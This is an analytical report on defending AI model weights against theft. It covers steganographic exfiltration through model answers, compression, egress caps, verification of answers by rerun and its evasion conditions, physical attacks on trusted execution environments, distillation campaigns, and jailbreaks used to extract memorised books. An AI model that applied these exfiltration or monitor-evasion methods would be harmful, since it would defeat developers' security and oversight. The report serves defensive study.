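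## Experiments on protecting weights: limiting traffic, encrypting and tracing

Much of the equipment that RAND's experts argued about did not yet exist in 2024, but researchers have since tested several defences on fairly small models. They have tried to slow the transfer of weights out of a data centre, to hide the weights from whoever operates the machine, and to mark copies so that the owner can trace them. Each experiment tests a defence against one kind of attack, usually simulated, so a good result doesn't show that the defence would stop other kinds.

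### Size as a defence

A thief who steals weights over a network has to move a very large file, and a thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to move it slowly:

time to leak = bits to move ÷ bits that can leave unnoticed per day

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, or about 12.5 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in a few hours over an unrestricted connection, but would need almost three and a half years if sending more than 10 gigabits a day raised an alarm. By then the model would probably have lost most of its commercial value, though it might still be dangerous. The developer can slow the theft further by letting less data out, although the thief can speed it up by compressing the file.

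Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put figures on both. They imagined an attacker who had already taken over a server that runs the model but could not walk out with a disk. The developer inspects all traffic leaving the server, so the attacker has to use steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking messages. Here the messages are the model's ordinary answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days needed is

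T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits the model sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker uses, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a chance p of detecting the attack on any given day, the attacker's chance of finishing first is (1 − p)^T.

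Brown and colleagues applied this to a model meant to resemble GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assumed that the attacker could use up to 200,000 accounts a day, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million users, and could hide data in up to a tenth of each answer. The table gives the leak times at these upper limits. A tested model stayed close to its original accuracy when compressed by a factor of up to about 14, and Brown and colleagues assumed a factor of 32.

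| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 14 times | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 14 months | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |

The kind of answer a service sends can affect the speed of a leak more than compression does. Adding one image per user per day makes the leak 51 times faster, a bigger effect than compressing the weights 32 times.

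How much compression helps the thief also depends on how good the monitoring is. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, which gives an attacker using text and images an 89 per cent chance of getting the whole model out uncompressed and a 99 per cent chance if it is compressed 14 times. With a 5 per cent chance of detection per day, the attacker's chance would be 0.2 per cent without compression and 65 per cent with it. Both calculations assume that sending more data per day doesn't make the attacker easier to notice, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation.

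### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, which reduces the denominator of the formula. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists such caps among the measures the company activated in May 2025 (ASL-3 is the third of its "AI Safety Levels"). Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected the caps to become low enough over time that "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise gained significant control of its systems. This implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. An outsider would need to know the caps to calculate the leak time.

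In a longer report, Anthropic listed egress limits alongside two-person approval for certain actions and controls on which software staff computers may run. It aimed these measures at non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical LessWrong post, quotes the company's policy as also excluding "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. Egress limits could not stop such insiders if they could copy the weights to a portable drive.

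Limiting traffic is difficult mainly because a popular service has to send out a lot of data. If 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends 24 trillion bits daily, almost as much as the 28.8 trillion bits of the model in Brown and colleagues' example. A cap high enough to serve all these customers would therefore let an attacker who could use the full capacity copy out the whole model in little more than a day. The cap works only together with monitoring, which forces the attacker to hide among the customers and use a small part of the capacity.

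Brown and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with proposing in 2024 to limit uploads strictly and to compress the model's answers so that the limit can be even lower. They also suggest physically separating the language model from the servers that produce images and speech. The server holding the language model's weights would then need only enough bandwidth for text, which would move a service with video from the bottom row of the table to the top. The servers holding the image and video models' weights would still need more bandwidth, but those models may be less dangerous or less valuable.

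To set caps on outbound traffic, a developer has to find out what data leaves its systems and why. Anthropic reported that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

### How far weights can shrink

Companies compress models to run them faster and on cheaper hardware, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much more, because the damage can be repaired afterwards with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this with two versions of Qwen2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

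| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than 16-bit weights | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

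The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Repairing it took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 per cent of the 7 trillion Alibaba had used to train it. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights, not from the repair.

Brown and colleagues describe this result as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The difference hardly affects their argument. A bigger problem is that the larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap. At about three bits per weight, an existing compression method did just as well as the new one.

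The paper's largest compression ratios have less support. Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief might compress Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, by a factor of 160. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and never repaired the model or tested its answers. Even the 32-fold compression in their theft calculation is more than they tried on either Qwen2 model.

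The gain from compression also depends on how the developer stores the weights. Kimi K3 is released at about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make the file about four times smaller, not 14. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so a compressed model could score well on it and still be much worse at long programming tasks, which account for much of the value of today's leading models.

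Brown and colleagues conclude that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. Their measurements support this for a service that sends text and images, where the time falls from 118 days to eight, but only if a model with 1.8 trillion weights compresses as well as one with 1.5 billion. For a text-only service, the theft would still take more than a year with the same compression.

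Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights to hinder a thief. Extra training made a small model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add little to the time needed to leak it. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed another defence: regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about this defence can undo the rearrangement. They recovered a single layer easily, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

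### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

A traffic cap limits how much data leaves. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tried to limit how much of that data can be stolen weights. Keri Warr, a co-author, works for Anthropic.

The method checks a language model's answers for hidden data by rerunning the calculation that produced them. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible choice, and the software picks one using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the same model, question and seed can rerun the calculation and get almost the same answer. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens, and the rerun can expose those changes.

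In the proposed system, the developer logs every question, answer and random seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have produced. Even untampered answers don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently without tampering. An attacker can hide data only in the choice of these tokens without risking being flagged.

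They tested the method on four openly released models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 questions. For the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic without being noticed, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Under the paper's assumptions, this upper limit applies to any hiding technique, because they calculated it from the tokens that the check would accept.

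Rinberg and colleagues write that their method would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days if the service sends 1,000 gigabits a day, but they probably meant gigabytes. Elsewhere they assume a terabyte of traffic per day, which fits those times. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days without their method and more than 1,600 with it. The slowdown is 200-fold in either case.

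The paper also gives two rates for false alarms. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or one honest token in 100, but the body gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The charts show the rate in per cent, so the abstract may be missing a per cent sign. A security team would need to know which rate is right before deciding how many people to hire to investigate alarms.

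The slowdown may also be smaller in practice, because it is measured against an attacker who can fill whole answers with data, which simpler filters might already catch. Brown and colleagues' more careful attacker hides about 5 bits in each word. If the 0.5 per cent refers to the roughly 16 bits that a freely chosen token can carry, the check would allow about a tenth of a bit per word, slowing that attacker about 50 times. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could shrink their one-terabyte model 14 times, the 200 days would become about 14.

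Conditions in a busy data centre may weaken the check further. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question with the same seed 1,000 times to a commercial OpenAI model. When they mapped the different ways the answers continued, about 5 per cent of the points had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2 per cent for a model on their own hardware. The more answers vary without tampering, the more places an attacker has to hide data. The researchers did not test a common method of speeding up models, in which a smaller model drafts the answer. The check also performed slightly worse with very long questions.

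The guarantee depends on several parts of the system that the attacker must not control:

- The checking server has to run the right code, even though the attacker has taken over the server that produces the answers.
- The logs have to be complete and impossible to alter unnoticed.
- The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the developer will check.
- Every outgoing message has to belong to an incoming question.

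The attacker must also be unable to manipulate the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In one place they allow an outside attacker to choose the seed, but in an appendix they warn that the guarantee weakens sharply if an attacker can manipulate the randomness.

The method doesn't cover thefts through developers' laptops, backups or stolen hardware. The second Fireworks intrusion, for example, reached development machines, which this kind of check would not have monitored. The method also misses messages that an attacker sends through the timing of the answers, as in Lampson's covert channels, and it doesn't stop a competitor from training an imitation on ordinary answers.

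The check also detects theft without necessarily stopping it. A developer could hold back each answer until it passes, but this would mean checking every answer and making customers wait. Checking a sample afterwards takes less computing. The trusted server can process a finished answer all at once, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing it token by token. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A thief who spread the leak over many months would face many checks, but one who used 10,000 servers at once might finish before anyone saw the first alarm.

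### Keeping weights from the machine's operator

Traffic limits depend on the developer controlling the data centre. When a model runs on a cloud company's or customer's machines, the weights also need protection from the operator, which a trusted execution environment is designed to provide. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. The processor uses a secret key to sign a proof, called an attestation, that it is genuine and running the approved software. The developer releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid.

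Protection slows a model and leaves gaps even when it works as intended. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites measurements that it adds about 10 to 20 per cent to the time a model takes to respond. The encryption covers data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processor, which does most of the computing. The weights are unencrypted in the graphics processor's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow, so access rules protect them there. If a model is spread over many machines, any machine without the protection exposes the weights it holds.

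By the end of October 2025, university researchers had published three physical attacks on these environments. All require someone to open the server and place a small device between the main processor and its memory.

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Type of memory | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 (older) | Under $1,000 |
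| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium led the work on Battering RAM, and groups at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States developed WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, which can do more damage than exposing the data on one machine. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and a developer who trusts the signature would send it the weights. TEE.fail showed that stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which relies on the main processor's attestation.

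Intel and AMD replied that attacks with physical access to the memory are outside what these products are designed to stop. Nvidia pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. This leaves a gap for a developer who wants protection from the operator, since the operator can open the server at any time. The equipment for these attacks is also too cheap to deter anyone who wants weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the developer's own building, guards, cameras and locked cabinets can make the attacks much harder. The environments are still useful against an intruder who reaches the machine only over a network.

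CloakLM is a program designed to make weights less useful to someone who reads them directly from a graphics processor's memory or from the connection leading to it. Software normally stores each part of a model in one block, in a predictable order, so the model is easy to reassemble. CloakLM splits these blocks into small pieces, scatters them across the memory and can reshuffle them from time to time. The model still runs normally because the serving software keeps a record of where each piece is.

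Jain and colleagues simulated a thief who had copied the memory of an unprotected machine and knew the model's architecture. The thief could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method could not reassemble even a 64-megabyte model in that time. CloakLM also sends extra traffic over the connection, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Each reshuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown once the model was running, as long as reshuffles were rare.

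These results are hard to interpret because the scattered pieces are still unencrypted. The simulated thief tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A better thief might match pieces by the patterns in their numbers, but the tests did not include this attack. Brown and colleagues found that rearranging weights stopped a naive attacker but not one who had adapted to the defence, so scattering the pieces could fail in the same way. To test spying on the connection, Jain and colleagues used recorded traffic instead of real equipment, and a small image classifier instead of a language model.

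CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and serving software are trustworthy, so it wouldn't stop the attacker in either of the traffic studies. Jain and colleagues describe its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

A more ambitious idea is to keep the weights in hardware that can output only tokens, through a narrow connection. Gekker and colleagues call this device a secure weight module, and the weights would enter it encrypted. If one module produced 1,000 tokens a second at 16 bits each, an attacker who controlled every bit of its output would still need about 25 years to extract Kimi K3's weights. With a thousand modules leaking different parts at once, it would take nine days, so a large service would still need to cap its total traffic and check the answers in some way.

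The experts ranked both this module and trusted execution environments among the ten most important priorities, but neither among the six most cost-effective. This may be because new chips are expensive to design and it is hard to keep up with AI hardware that changes every year or two. The attacks of 2025 show that a module would also have to resist someone who opens it.

### Tracing a copy after it leaks

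Mistral said its leaked model carried a watermark, which can show whose copy was leaked. To add such a forensic watermark, the owner makes tiny changes to selected weights. The changes differ for each copy and encode a message that someone can read if they know which weights to check.

Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit message into one layer of a model to record when and where a copy was in use. They considered this the most promising of the defences they tested, because it takes little computing time and is fairly robust. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip once the data were loaded. They then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Less than 3 per cent of the mark's raw bits were wrong afterwards, and error correction recovered the whole message. An error-correcting code of the size they describe can repair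 errors in only about 1.4 per cent of the bits, so the error rate must have been well below 3 per cent whenever the recovery succeeded.

The test of the mark was mild compared with what a thief might do. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test used. The test also did not include compression, so it is unknown whether a mark would survive the kind of theft that Brown and colleagues describe. They say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark either.

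An owner normally needs the weights to read the mark. The owner can examine a copy posted on a public website, but not one that an intelligence service keeps to itself. If a competitor runs the stolen model and sells only its answers, the owner may need a court order to inspect the weights.

Even a readable mark identifies only the copy that leaked, not the person who took it. If intruders steal a model from a customer's server, the stolen copy carries that customer's mark, and the customer may get the blame. Within the developer's own organization, a mark that records the server and the time could narrow the list of suspects, particularly alongside access logs, but it would help less if a hundred engineers had been using the same copy.

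Watermarks can still deter a company that has signed a contract and knows that a leak would be traced to it. If a developer shares weights with ten customers and a copy leaks, the watermark may narrow the suspects to one, whom the developer can sue and refuse to supply again. But as Mistral's case showed, a watermark can't recall a copy or stop anyone from running it.

The defences therefore work at different stages of a theft, and the table compares what they cost.

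| Defence | When it acts | Cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Before copying, by keeping the operator away from readable weights | Responses take about 10 to 20 per cent longer; the server needs physical protection |
| Secure weight module | Before and during copying, by releasing only answers at a limited rate | New hardware, at a price nobody can yet state reliably |
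| CloakLM | During copying from memory, and afterwards by making the pieces harder to reassemble | 1.5 to 3 seconds per reshuffle; about 1.1 seconds more loading time per gigabyte |
| Egress limit | During copying, by slowing it and making large transfers stand out | Control of every outgoing flow of data; less room for images and video |
| Training against compression | During copying, by keeping the file slightly larger | 100 million tokens of extra training for a gain of 3 to 10 per cent |
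| Checking answers against a rerun | During copying, by exposing hidden data | A trusted second server, complete logs and computing time for the reruns |
| Forensic watermark | After copying, by showing which copy leaked | About a tenth of a second for each marked layer, plus a record of who received which copy |

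## Experiments on copying through a model's answers

Even if a developer guards its weights file perfectly, anyone who can ask the model questions can learn something about its weights and training data, because the model calculates every answer from its weights and training leaves traces of the data in them. Brown and colleagues' attacker had to take over a server before hiding stolen weights in the model's answers, but an ordinary customer needs only an account to ask questions. Researchers with accounts have recovered a small part of some models' weights and long passages of the books that models learned from. American AI companies also accuse competitors of using accounts to train imitations of their models.

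### One layer of the weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract precise weights from commercial language models through normal queries. They recovered only the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every token that could come next. If p is the question, g(p) is the list of h numbers that the earlier layers produce from it, and W is the table of weights in the last layer, then

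scores = W × g(p)

A model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but h is only a few thousand. For Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, h is 2,048, so its lists of scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. A researcher can find h by collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The researcher can also recover W from the same lists, except that its columns come out mixed together in an unknown way.

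Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could check. They found the hidden dimension h to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and discovered that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not show customers the full lists of scores, but some revealed enough for Carlini and colleagues to reconstruct them. Recovering the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they spent under $200 to find the hidden dimension, h, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

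The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the biggest LLaMA model, where h is 8,192 and there are 32,000 tokens, it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total, which isn't enough to run the model. Other researchers have reconstructed entire small networks from their answers, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods don't extend to commercial language models, which are far larger, accept only tokens as input and give outputs with limited precision.

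After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. They could do this because most customers want the text of an answer, not the scores behind it. But a provider can't withhold the text, and an imitator needs nothing else.

### What distillation copies

Carlini and colleagues distinguish high-fidelity copies of a model, which give nearly the same output as the original for every input, from accurate copies, which only have to perform as well on some kind of task. In distillation, the distiller collects questions and answers from a stronger model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) to produce similar answers. The aim is normally an accurate copy.

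The student model keeps its own architecture and starts from its own weights, which somebody still has to train on a large amount of text. It learns most about the kinds of questions the distiller asked. A distiller has little reason to collect refusals, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that imitations are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Early imitations were less capable than they looked. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they hardly improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning unless the answers they were trained on covered the same kind of task.

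Later student models came much closer to their teachers because they learned from long worked solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its own model R1, which is about 20 times larger. The student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8 per cent. The same small model solved 47 per cent when it was trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions. The gap between the student and R1 was wider on a programming test, where the student scored 57 per cent and R1 scored 66.

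DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all its reasoning, so its experiment shows what is possible under good conditions. A competitor usually sees less, because many companies now hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, called its chain of thought, or show customers only a summary. That reasoning is valuable to imitators, which is why so many of the alleged campaigns tried to recover it.

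### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically. Neither quotation includes the number of accounts or exchanges.

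Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

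Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the table also includes a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
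| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | No figure given |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company to collect conversations, and that SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors. A developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a question.

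These volumes are large enough to matter. Alibaba's alleged total is almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its 2025 experiment. The answers would also cost far less than training a leading model from scratch. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models involved, 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3.8 million, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. This figure assumes the answer length and excludes the cost of the questions and of training the student.

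But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. It says Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed customers the answers as if its model Kimi had written them, and saved at least some for training. If so, Moonshot exposed its customers' secrets, and one customer, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly gave Anthropic internal code and working passwords from several large companies.

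The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three had answered the February accusation by publication. In September Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The same article quotes China's Commerce Ministry as finding "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. In an earlier dispute over Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry. He is right, and American companies do it to each other too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that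 Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's outputs. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't answer the accusation of using thousands of false accounts.

### How much the imitations owe to the originals

US security agencies support Anthropic's general account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six developers of distilling US models and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

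Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek collected answers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had also released R1 in January 2025, months before the stated collection period ended. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the list, but not the stated dates.

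The case of Kimi K3 is also disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5. Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published the same month, describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models and doesn't mention Fable.

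Anthropic can see the traffic, so it is well placed to count exchanges and recognise groups of accounts. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect most of its evidence. The counts also don't show how much a student model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Measuring distillation's effect on K3 would require training the model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and only Moonshot has everything needed to do that.

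It is therefore reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but how much it contributed is unclear. Even a very good student would have different weights from Claude and make different mistakes, and its developer would still have paid for its own chips, engineers and initial training. But these differences may matter little to someone worried about competition or dangerous abilities if the student can do the same work.

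### How models memorise their training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. It usually learns general patterns, but if it is trained on the same passage many times, it can reduce its errors by memorising the passage itself. The passage is then spread across weights that the model also uses for other things, so nobody can find and delete it as they could a separate file. The model outputs the passage when given the right preceding words.

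Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They generated large amounts of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 of them came from the training data. Some contained names, telephone numbers and addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

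These researchers searched for any memorised text, so their results did not show how much of a particular work a model contained. In later experiments, researchers started with a known book and measured how much of it they could extract from a model.

### How much of a book comes back

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. They gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the book's exact words. Because they had the weights, they could calculate this directly instead of running the same prompt thousands of times.

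The test is strict, because a model has to give the correct token an average probability of about 98.6 per cent to have a 50 per cent chance of reproducing 50 tokens without a mistake (0.986⁵⁰ is roughly one half). By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, could reproduce passages covering 42 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure for a similar-sized LLaMA model from 2023 was only 4.4 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13 per cent.

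In further work, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce almost the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. The 42 per cent figure is lower because it counts only passages that are very likely to come out perfectly, while a continuous text can contain occasional errors and still be nearly complete. They also found that most models do not memorise most books, either wholly or in part, so Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter are an extreme combination.

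*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four models that companies offered online. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book and, if the reply was close enough to the real text, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, but the researchers had to get around the refusal training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages.

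| Model | Complied without a jailbreak? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers chose different settings for each model to get as much text as possible. GPT-4.1 also eventually refused to continue, so it may have memorised much more than the researchers extracted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals gave less protection, because the researchers got past them and recovered almost the entire book. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones from the same developers may behave differently. Some attempts failed, and a single world-famous novel isn't representative of a whole training set.

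The Harry Potter results are a poor guide to the risk for private data. Copies and quotations of the book appear all over the internet, so a model's training data may contain the same sentences hundreds of times, while a patient's record may appear only once. The researchers also had the book and could check every word, whereas an outsider looking for an unknown secret may be unable to tell a real record from a plausible invention. These experiments never recovered most of the training text, but the GPT-2 results show that passages that aren't famous can also be extracted.

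### A released model as a partial copy of its data

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it also publishes any training data the weights have memorised. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 70B has nearly all of the first Harry Potter book in a form that a computer can turn back into text. As with Books3, deleting the download page would not affect those copies. A developer that wants to keep its dataset secret may therefore publish parts of it by accident, and may not know which parts.

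A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still filter the answers or replace the model when it finds a problem. Someone with the weights can avoid those controls and calculate probabilities directly, as Cooper and colleagues did.

Courts have not agreed on whether a model's weights are legally a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics, because simple requests made the models output them. A week earlier, an English judge ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. The cases concerned different laws and kinds of work. The experiments suggest that the answer should depend on the model and the text, since the same model can contain almost all of one book and hardly any of another.

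### What the defences cost

A rate limit caps how many questions an account can ask in a given time. It costs little to run but works badly against someone with many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every 100 seconds per account. With a limit of 100 a day, that volume would have required nearly 30,000 accounts, and Anthropic reports that a single proxy network ran more than 20,000 at once. The same limit would disrupt honest customers whose programs send hundreds of requests. Moonshot's alleged relay averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, which no sensible limit would stop.

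Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and bans whole groups. When it banned Alibaba's first group, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic also shows customers summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. One developer tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting the full version. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 made Z.ai give up trying to copy that model's cybersecurity skills, but Z.ai then turned to models with weaker protection, including one of Anthropic's.

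The US agencies also advise companies to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as limiting the depth of reasoning or secretly switching the customer to a weaker model. If the company suspects the wrong customer, that customer unknowingly pays for worse answers. Determined distillers may notice the change, since the agencies report that some test the quality of the answers.

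Output filters can block answers that match the training data. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped every word-for-word match, but showed that slightly altered requests still produced near-copies of the memorised text. A stricter filter would catch more of these but also block more legitimate quotations.

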